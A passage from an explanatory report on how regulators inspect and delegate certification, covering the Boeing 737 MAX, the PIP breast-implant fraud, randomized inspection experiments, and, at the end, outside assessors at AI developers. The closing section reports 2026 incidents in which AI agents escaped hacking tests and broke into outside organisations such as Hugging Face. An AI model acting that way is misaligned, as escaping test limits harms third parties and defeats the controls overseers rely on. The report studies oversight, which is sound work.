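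If Boeing and the FAA followed the process and two of the aircraft still crashed, stricter enforcement of the old rules would not have been enough. The FAA had meant to keep safety-critical work for itself, but it relied on Boeing's description to identify that work. Boeing had described MCAS as a small addition to a familiar system, which made it look safe to delegate. Even a regulator with a large staff could make the same mistake if the firm decides how to describe each change.

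### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can steer an aircraft without a command from the pilot. Before delegating findings on critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react, such as Boeing's assumption that they would respond within four seconds.

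The law keeps delegation but gives the FAA more control over it. The FAA approves each member of a company's unit, and members can contact the agency directly. The FAA can also penalise managers who interfere with their work. Congress also required an expert panel to examine Boeing's unit. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that made retaliation against its members harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs.

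Another provision set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify airliners without modern crew alerting. It would have blocked the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which were still awaiting approval. Congress lifted the deadline for them that month, on condition that the whole MAX fleet eventually receive additional safety features.

### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, minutes after an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 left Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of its fuselage. The panel, called a door plug, filled the space for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. All 177 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory so that a supplier's crew could repair rivets beside it,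 then closed it without refitting the bolts. Nobody made the required record of the work, so no inspector knew that the plug needed checking.

In November 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for MAXs. A government inspector therefore approved this aircraft, so delegation of the final certificate cannot explain the failure. When the inspector approved it, cabin panels already covered the place where the bolts should have been. Hutchinson had faced the same difficulty at the Tay Bridge, where paint covered the repaired castings.

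In June 2025 the safety board put most of the blame on Boeing, for failing to train and supervise its workers in the process for removing parts. It also found that the FAA's surveillance and audits had been ineffective. Boeing had repeatedly broken its own rules for recording removed parts. Although the FAA had inspectors at the factory, it had neither recognised how widespread the problem was nor made Boeing fix it.

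After the accident, the FAA grounded 171 MAX 9s for inspection and spent six weeks auditing production at Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage. The agency found repeated quality-control failures at both companies. The New York Times reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks.

### A limit on output

On 24 January 2024 the FAA told Boeing it could not build more than 38 MAXs a month until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control. The cap gave the FAA an option between fining Boeing and halting production. A halt would have hurt airlines, suppliers and thousands of workers, while fines are small compared with the price of an airliner. In September 2025, for example, the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024.

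If Boeing could build and sell four more aircraft a month at $50 million each, the cap would delay $200 million of sales every month, more than 60 times the proposed fine. The FAA could also raise the cap gradually as Boeing improved, without waiting for a court ruling.

However, a production cap affects a company only if the company could otherwise build more. Boeing made fewer than 38 MAXs a month for much of 2024 and early 2025, partly because it had slowed its factory and partly because of a strike. The cap may still have kept managers from hurrying to catch up. In October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production, the FAA raised the cap to 42 a month.

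### Delegation restored

The FAA's proposed fine covered an allegation that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Later that month, on 29 September 2025, the FAA began returning some authority to Boeing, and the two started issuing airworthiness certificates for some new MAXs and 787s in alternate weeks. The FAA had taken over issuing certificates for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects.

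The FAA (2026) said that eight months of data showed comparable quality findings whether it or Boeing had issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing them for all new MAXs and 787s. The FAA tested this change more carefully than it had an earlier attempt to restore the authority. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, on the blog View from the Wing, the Inspector General found that FAA officials made that attempt in August 2023 without objective criteria, and with only three inspections to support the change for the 787.

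Comparable findings suggest that Boeing's unit was no more lenient than the government's inspectors at the final check. They are weaker evidence about faults that neither group could see by then, such as missing bolts behind a cabin panel. Boeing's staff also knew that the FAA was comparing results, so they may have been more careful than usual. The FAA argues more convincingly that its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they may see a fault before someone covers it.

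The FAA has kept more of the work of certifying designs for itself. When it certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, it said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerting and human factors (how people use machines). These were the areas in which it had earlier failed to understand MCAS well enough. It also required changes to the flight-control software and a redesigned engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure. The two approvals in 2026 came after years of delay, whereas the earlier MAX was certified less than five years after the application, without an examination of its main danger.

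By late 2026, Boeing was again certifying its finished aircraft, under an authorisation that the FAA had renewed for three years in May 2025. FAA inspectors remained at its factories. The FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026, and *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that this triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Under terms Congress set in 2022, airlines have three years to equip their existing MAXs with a better check on the angle sensors and a way for pilots to switch off a false stall warning.

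## The paid certifier of PIP breast implants

In the European Union, a company that makes medical devices hires an outside firm to check it, whereas Boeing's own employees check its aircraft for the FAA. Usually no government official examines a medical device before doctors use it. From 1997 to 2010, the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For more than seven of those years, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. It sold nearly half a million implants between 2001 and 2010 and exported 84 per cent of its output, according to W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026).

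### How notified bodies work

The EU calls these private certifiers notified bodies, because a member state designates each one and notifies the European Commission and the other states. The manufacturer picks and pays its notified body. If the notified body is satisfied, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on its product and sell it throughout the EU.

A 1993 directive set the rules that applied to PIP. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) describes the procedure for the riskiest devices, a class that has included breast implants since 2003. The notified body first audited the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking the product, and had to visit the factory. It also examined a dossier on the product's design. It then inspected the manufacturer periodically to check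 that the company was following its own procedures.

The notified body could demand any information it needed, visit unannounced and have products tested. If the manufacturer no longer met the requirements and did not correct the problem, the notified body had to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. But most of its work concerned procedures and documents, and a notified body could certify an implant for years without opening one.

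Like other auditors paid by the firms they check, a notified body has a reason to be lenient, because a manufacturer that dislikes a strict auditor can hire another. The directive required notified bodies to be independent and competent but let manufacturers choose and pay them. Researchers later changed this kind of arrangement in an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### What PIP hid and what it left in the books

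TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. On 15 March 2004 it also certified PIP's silicone implant design, which specified Nusil medical gel. Auditors from a sister company, TÜV Rheinland France, carried out the audits or took part in them.

TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never had an implant tested. Whenever PIP's staff learned an audit was coming, they hid the unapproved gel. They also deleted purchases of that gel from the company's database, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court.

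PIP did not falsify its records of Nusil purchases, however. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought no Nusil at all, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. An auditor could have compared the two figures using a simple balance:

gel used = stock at the start + gel bought − stock at the end

If an average implant held 300 grams, PIP would have needed six tonnes of gel for that year's implants. It bought none, so it would have had to start the year with at least six tonnes in stock, after a period of buying less. An auditor could have asked to see the stock, or asked the supplier how much it had delivered.

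France's health products regulator, then called AFSSAPS, inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010. It found that PIP had made many implants with a gel other than the one in the design dossier. The implants were at risk of rupturing early, and the gel could cause inflammation, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. Criminal investigators dated the fraud to October 2002, and in 2016 an appeal court convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence.

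### What a certifier owes a patient

PIP could not compensate the women, so many of them sued TÜV. Because TÜV's contract was with PIP, courts had to decide whether a certifier also has a legal duty to the patients who rely on its certificate.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. A German appeal court rejected her claim. It held that certification was meant to meet the conditions for selling a device, not to protect patients, and that letting outsiders sue under the contract would extend the certifier's liability indefinitely. It also found that TÜV was not at fault, because announced visits were enough when nobody suspected PIP.

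Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required. In February 2017 the EU court ruled that, contrary to the German appeal court's view, the purpose of a notified body is to protect the people who use the device. But it found no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, since the directive said only that a notified body *may* do these things.

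The court limited that discretion by requiring a notified body to act with due diligence. If there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps needed to find out whether the certificate should stand. The court reasoned that the duty to withdraw bad certificates would otherwise be "a dead letter".

The Court of Justice of the European Union left national law to decide when a certifier that breaks these duties must pay patients. Notified bodies had to carry liability insurance, but the court did not accept this as showing that the directive gave patients a right to compensation. The same conduct by TÜV could therefore lead to different results in different countries. Before the ruling, French patients had won in court and German patients had lost every case, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

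The ruling also gives notified bodies an incentive to examine fewer records. A notified body has to investigate only when it has evidence of a problem, and much of that evidence is in records it has no general duty to inspect. If it doesn't open them, it can't as easily be blamed for ignoring what they contain. Audit duties for AI developers could have the same weakness if auditors are held responsible only for warning signs they happen to see.

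### The French judgments

French courts disagreed for a decade about whether TÜV was liable. In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held it liable and ordered it to pay 1,700 women €3,400 each, €5.8 million in total, as an advance on their damages. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence then cleared TÜV, finding that it had met its obligations as a certifier. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported that the women had to repay the money. A civil court in Paris also found no proof of fault in another woman's case.

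In 2018 the Cour de cassation overturned the judgment that had cleared TÜV. In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable in a separate case, and the Paris appeal court also held it liable in May. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV's lawyer responded that the Paris decision contradicted both the EU ruling and a Versailles judgment from that January.

The Cour de cassation settled the question of fault on 25 May 2023. It accepted that TÜV had no general duty to examine PIP's business records, but TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department between November 2004 and February 2009. They had also told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. The court therefore treated the missing Nusil purchases as evidence TÜV already had, which obliged TÜV to make an unannounced visit. The German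 courts had based their decisions on the understanding that TÜV never inspected business records.

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a second judgment from the same day, dealt with warning signs that TÜV Rheinland France's auditors had recognised but played down. They had found large and recurring departures from PIP's approved procedures for sterilising implants, and problems with how it handled complaints and reports of harm, yet they recommended keeping the certificate. The auditors also grew closer to PIP over time, which resembles what Grabosky and Braithwaite found in Australian agencies.

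The Cour de cassation also had to consider when TÜV should have caught PIP, because TÜV's negligence could not have harmed women who received implants before then. The judges in Aix-en-Provence had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. The judges in Paris had held it responsible only for those sold from September 2006, although the purchasing records already showed the shortfall in 2004. The Cour de cassation rejected both dates as inconsistent with the lower courts' own findings. In the Aix-en-Provence case, those findings pointed to the audit of 24 to 26 November 2004. The court sent the rest of that case to the appeal court in Lyon.

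The 2023 judgments also extended compensation to women outside the EU, because the CE mark had given them confidence in the implants too. Women could claim for anxiety after health authorities advised regular check-ups or removal, even if their own implants showed no sign of damage. The court held certifiers to the same duty in two more PIP rulings in 2024, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

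Until 2026, French courts had ordered TÜV to pay only advances while doctors assessed the women. On 29 January 2026, the Toulon court awarded 371 women, 341 of them British, final damages of between €6,000 and €47,000 each. Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* reports that their lawyer, Olivier Aumaître, expected a series of similar decisions over the following two years.

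### TÜV's defence

TÜV has consistently argued that PIP deceived it too and showed its inspectors false documents, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants*. PIP's staff did deceive the auditors by hiding the gel and doctoring the database, and the auditors saw no evidence that PIP was buying industrial silicone. This explains why TÜV did not find the wrong gel, but not why it failed to notice that the right gel was missing, since the records of the right gel were accurate.

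TÜV's better argument is that the discrepancy is obvious only in hindsight. It told the Cour de cassation that PIP bought many raw materials and made several kinds of implant. To spot the shortfall, an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much the relevant implants needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV argued that nobody would do this unless they already suspected fraud. Under professional standards, auditors had to check samples of a firm's records, not reconcile all of them.

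That fairly describes the work for a year in which PIP bought some Nusil gel, but too little. It is much less convincing for 2004, when there were no Nusil orders to pick out. The gel was also the main ingredient of the product, and TÜV had certified the design that specified it in March 2004. When TÜV's auditors looked at purchasing that November, they could have asked to see the latest Nusil invoice.

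TÜV also said that it had little outside warning. It told the court, citing a report by French health authorities, that about 0.04 per cent of PIP's silicone implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, around the average for all makers, and that the rate rose only at the end of 2009. Hospitals sent incident reports to the authorities, and the rules did not require anyone to send them to notified bodies. The Cour de cassation did not need to decide whether these reports should have alarmed TÜV, because the purchasing records were enough. If TÜV's figures are right, checking the accounts would have revealed the fraud years earlier than watching for injuries.

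The French courts may have been too confident about surprise visits. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) held that such visits would necessarily have exposed the hidden gel. This is probably true of a first surprise visit, because PIP hid the gel only when it knew that auditors were coming. If TÜV had routinely visited unannounced, PIP might have kept the gel hidden all the time. That would have been harder, because staff needed the gel for production, but not impossible.

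### The 2017 rules

The European Commission recommended in 2013 that notified bodies make unannounced visits. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the Schmitt ruling left it unclear whether they had to. Two months after the ruling, the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation, which requires the visits and has applied since May 2021.

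Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers at least once a year and also make a surprise visit at least once every five years, during which they test a sample of the products. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so this rule would normally have led to at least one surprise visit. For the riskiest devices, the notified body must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices. This last check works even if the manufacturer knows the auditors are coming, but nobody made it at PIP.

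The Regulation also limits familiarity between auditors and manufacturers. A lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Before a member state designates a notified body, experts from the Commission and other countries help to assess its competence. But manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body, so the original conflict of interest remains. Legal liability partly offsets it, since a notified body that may have to compensate thousands of patients has more to lose than one client's fees.

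### Cost, delay and the proposed changes

Manufacturers complain that the new rules made certification slow and expensive. Small companies have found this hardest, and some devices sell in such small numbers that a new certificate may not be worth its cost. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for certifying older devices under the new rules to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, because notified bodies could not process the applications in time. Stricter inspection can also harm patients if the delay causes a useful device to leave the market.

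In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Regulation. Notified bodies responded with an open letter to the European Parliament and national governments. According to *Medizinprodukte*, a statement by the association of Germany's TÜV companies, the proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits and relax the requirements for high-risk devices. The association's director, Joachim Bühler, said that in many cases nobody would discover a safety defect until someone suspected one or had been hurt.

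The association has a financial interest in the outcome, because its members sell audits, and it warned that the changes threatened the notified bodies' finances. Still, if it has described the proposal correctly, surprise visits would again depend mainly on suspicion, much as they did under the Schmitt ruling. PIP's purchasing records contained grounds for suspicion for more than five years, but the auditors who checked purchasing did not act on them. Legislators who want to save money on surprise visits could at least keep the check on quantities, which needs little more than the purchasing and production records.

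Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the proposal, which is not yet law, on 3 December 2026. It supported the aim of faster and simpler procedures but insisted that patient safety standards should not fall, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to halve assessment fees for small companies that make devices for children or for patients with rare diseases, and to spare manufacturers a full reassessment after certain updates. The TÜV-Verband warned the same day that the reform would mean fewer independent checks.

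## Experiments on inspectors and auditors

The dispute over surprise audits of medical device makers depends partly on how many faults such audits would find. The PIP case can't settle that, because it involves only one certifier and one fraud. Economists have tested inspection more directly by choosing at random which firms an inspector visits or which auditor a firm must use. Their experiments cover pollution and workplace injuries, which are common enough to measure.

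### Why disasters are poor evidence about inspection

The Davis-Besse, 737 MAX and PIP cases are well documented because something went wrong. Nobody holds an inquiry when a dam's owner repairs it after an inspector's visit, or when an airliner checked by the maker's own employees never crashes. An inquiry can establish how a particular inspection failed, but not how often that kind of inspection fails or how many accidents it prevents.

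Suppose that ten factories have had serious accidents, and that eight of them had chosen their own auditors. If 80 per cent of the factories without accidents also chose their own auditors, these cases give no reason to blame the arrangement.

Comparing inspected firms with uninspected ones can give a misleading estimate of what inspections achieve. Inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, so inspected firms may have more injuries than others even if every visit helps. The comparison can also overstate the benefit of inspections that follow an unusually bad year, because injuries would probably have fallen anyway. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which concerns the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), warns that the usual statistical corrections for such differences can produce highly inaccurate results.

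If a lottery decides which firms the inspectors visit, the inspected and uninspected firms will be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, such as how much the managers care about safety. Any later difference between the two groups is due to the inspections or to chance, and chance matters less as the groups get larger.

### The audit market in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private auditor, who measures its air and water pollution on three visits a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards were strong on paper. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. The EU now sets a similar limit for the lead auditors of medical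 device makers.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

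The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system and left the others under the old one. They picked the auditor for each reformed plant by lottery and paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

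In the second year the researchers added a reward for accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

### What honest audits changed

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for one pollutant, the fine dust from boiler chimneys, but the repeat checks found that 59 per cent did.

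Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Some plants were apparently much cleaner than their auditors had reported. Sampling costs money, which an auditor could save by writing down a figure just under the limit whether the plant was clean or dirty.

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5 per cent under the reformed one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the reformed plants, where the plant no longer chose and paid them and somebody might check their figures. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

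This is much better evidence than the PIP case that auditors favour clients who choose and pay them. It does not show that TÜV Rheinland was lenient for that reason, since TÜV Rheinland's auditors overlooked what was in PIP's records and did not invent readings. Duflo and colleagues expect auditors to have more reason to protect their reputations in markets with a few large firms, but they add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

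About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit. Pollution could fall by that much only because some plants were far above the limit.

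A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the estimate. Capping the highest readings shrinks the average effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine, because the same plants had histories of violations.

However, the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants had cleaned up but those slightly over the limit had not. This is probably because the regulator rarely acted against small violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or had its electricity cut off in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

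Better auditors also could not help at the roughly three in ten plants in the sample that filed no audit report in any given year, a share the reform did not change much. Even so, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and count only part of what the plants spent on reducing pollution.

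### Why nobody can say which change worked

Every reformed plant received all the changes, so comparing the two groups gives the effect of the whole package and not of any part. To separate the parts, the researchers would have needed some plants with only the lottery, others with only the repeat checks, and so on. With 473 plants, those groups would have been too small to give useful estimates.

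They also doubted that some parts would work alone. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can look for someone lenient. If inspectors repeat some readings but the plant still hires the auditor, auditors known for leniency will still attract clients. If a lottery assigns the auditors but the fee is too low, they can't afford to take the samples.

The evidence on individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, but this compares one year with another, and something else may have changed at the same time. Audit firms also reported more accurately on plants under the old system soon after a repeat check at one of those plants, presumably because they realised that someone might check these plants too.

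A government that adopts only some of the reforms tested in Gujarat can't assume it will get the same result. The EU's 2017 rules for medical devices, for example, added surprise visits and tests but still let manufacturers choose and pay their certifiers. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this conflict of interest is serious, but it can't show how far the added checks offset it.

### More inspections, little less pollution

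The same four economists ran a second experiment alongside the first, with the regulator's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random too, instead of sending inspectors where it thought best. Compliance rose only slightly.

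The researchers think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected most. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra visits were assigned at random, so inspectors were spread evenly across plants and found fewer extreme violators.

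Extreme violators were also the ones the regulator was willing to punish. In the condition for when compliance pays, doubling inspections raises p, the probability of inspection, but e, the probability of enforcement, is very low for a plant slightly over the limit. In the earlier example, the penalty is 50 million, compliance costs 10 million, and an inspection has an even chance of detecting the breach. If the regulator enforces in 10 per cent of cases, doubling p from 0.5 to 1 raises the expected penalty from 1.25 million to only 2.5 million, and the plant goes on polluting. If it enforces in 70 per cent of cases, the expected penalty rises from 8.75 million to 17.5 million, and the plant has reason to comply.

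Duflo and colleagues estimated the value of the regulator's judgement using a model in which the regulator sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. In their simulations, inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This result is less secure than the experiment's direct finding because it depends on how the model assumes the regulator chooses plants.

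This result is still a problem for governments that try to prevent regulatory capture by limiting inspectors' discretion. Inspectors who choose which sites to visit can spare their friends, but they can also act on a smell, a complaint or a firm's past excuses. In this case the regulator seems to have used its discretion mostly to pursue polluters, and choosing sites strictly at random would have made no use of what inspectors knew.

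But regulators need good information to use discretion well in choosing which plants to inspect, and Duflo and colleagues found that the Indian regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted. The NRC had the same problem at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which it inspected less because it considered the owner a good performer. A few random visits could test such beliefs, since they reach firms that nobody suspects. The Indian results are a reason not to spend most of the inspectors' time on random visits.

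### Random safety inspections in California

The Indian experiment tested extra visits to plants that the regulator already inspected. In California, the workplace safety agency had chosen some of its inspections at random, so researchers could later compare workplaces that received a random inspection with workplaces that did not, without arranging the inspections themselves.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, matched 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for a random inspection but weren't picked. Requiring eligibility excluded workplaces that the agency would never have considered, which might have been safer to begin with. According to a US Department of Labor review, they then compared how each group changed over time, so that lasting differences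 between workplaces would not distort the result.

Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries than the others and 26 per cent lower costs for compensating injured workers. The average compensation cost per injury was therefore probably about a fifth lower.

The researchers found no effect of inspections on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the survival of firms, although critics of workplace regulation often say that it destroys jobs. With about 400 workplaces in each group, they could have missed a small loss of jobs but would probably have noticed a large one.

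The result fits Scholz's report that American workplaces became safer after a penalty of any size, and the random selection makes it more convincing. It is weaker evidence about large companies, because the sample included only single-plant firms, according to Harvard's summary of the study (2012). The manager of such a firm probably meets the inspector in person and can order a repair the same day. At a company the size of Boeing, the person who meets the inspector may have to persuade several layers of management.

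### Choosing which workplaces to visit

If inspections reduce injuries, an agency with few inspectors has to decide where to send them to do the most good. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) notes that agencies can inspect only a tiny proportion of the sites they oversee and are unlikely to get much more money.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel, who also conducted the California study, used data from a federal programme in which OSHA had assigned some inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. This was a reduction of 9 per cent, as in the California study, and implies that a workplace in the programme would otherwise have had about 27 serious injuries in that time.

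They then used machine learning, in which software looks for patterns in past records, to predict where inspections would help most. An inspection may do little at a workplace with many injuries if the work is dangerous in ways that an inspector can't change. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it expected to prevent the most. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well, which is useful because injuries are easier to predict than the effect of an inspection.

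These estimates count only recorded injuries. In *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (The Regulatory Review, 2013), a University of Pennsylvania researcher argues that choosing workplaces by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that obey every rule, and misses firms that under-report injuries or have hazards that haven't yet seriously hurt anyone. A targeting method could therefore prevent many ordinary injuries and still overlook the most dangerous sites.

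The Pennsylvania team proposed to test other warning signs, including financial trouble and violations of unrelated regulations. Both appear in earlier cases. Boyce Hydro said it could not afford larger spillways at Edenville, and the Longview mill had received dozens of notices for pollution violations. A safety inspector might have visited the mill sooner because of such signs, but they would not have led the inspector to ask about the thickness of one tank's walls.

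### Publicising what inspectors find

An inspection can also influence firms that the inspector never visits, if they hear about it. In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases about workplaces with serious violations. It sent a release to local news outlets and trade publications when a fine was at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used a publicity threshold of $40,000 in fines in place of random assignment. A workplace fined slightly more than $40,000 is probably much like one fined slightly less, but only the first receives publicity. If other workplaces improve more after fines just above the threshold than after fines just below it, the publicity is the likely cause. This design is weaker than random assignment because it assumes that officials did not adjust particular fines to move them across the threshold.

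Johnson found that other workplaces then complied better and had fewer injuries. He estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Employers seem to have been trying to avoid bad publicity because their own workers might react to it in ways that cost the company money. According to an American Economic Association article on the study, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect.

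Press releases can't replace inspections, since an inspector has to find the violation first. Issuing them only for fines above a threshold also leaves out serious hazards that drew small penalties. For example, the workplace safety fines at Longview before the tank burst were far too small to trigger a federal press release.

### Frequent injuries and rare disasters

These experiments measure harms that are common. A disaster at a dam or reactor is so rare that a similar experiment would usually produce nothing to compare. Suppose that a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year and that better inspection halves it. In an experiment the size of the one on auditors in Gujarat, with about 240 plants in each group for two years, the expected numbers of disasters would be

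240 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.48

under the old system and 0.24 under the new one. About half of all such experiments would end without a single disaster in either group. Even if one occurred, it would say very little about which system was better.

Researchers could count minor injuries instead, but a workplace with fewer of them is not necessarily less likely to suffer a disaster. The injuries that inspectors investigated at Longview had little to do with corrosion in a tank. The results also do not show that a 9 per cent reduction in injuries would extend to explosions or dam failures, which often have different causes.

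The auditors in Gujarat also had an unusually simple task. A second technician could repeat a reading with the same equipment and compare the results. An engineer's opinion about how fast a crack will grow or how quickly a pilot will respond to a fault is harder to check, because two competent engineers may honestly disagree. If the first engineer earned a bonus for matching the second, he could learn to guess what the second would say. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat, the results might weaken after more than two years if the people making the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

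A regulator can test whether its inspectors notice faults even if it can't judge their work by counting disasters. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the person monitoring it reports the change. A regulator could do this with a flawed component or an altered record, provided the test created no danger. Before the Tay Bridge collapsed, Bouch could have shown his ironwork inspector a repaired casting and learned that the inspector couldn't recognise one.

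## Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution more honestly once the plants they checked no longer chose and paid them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, still choose most of the outsiders who examine them. In 2026, after their AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside researchers work inside their companies. These embedded assessors spend weeks or months working with a developer's internal models, records or staff, much as a resident inspector does at a nuclear plant. But they work for private organisations and can't order a developer to stop anything.

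### The incidents of summer 2026

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, without a person directing each one. Developers test how well their agents can hack, because an agent that is good at it could help criminals. They give the agents practice targets and try to keep them from reaching anything else.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of such a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own systems, even though it had complete access to them.

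Other cases soon emerged. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). On 4 August OpenAI (2026) said that two outside testing partners had seen models go beyond the limits of their tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran one of those tests. OpenAI identified six more incidents in September, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). California, which has sued OpenAI, counts 80 cases of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

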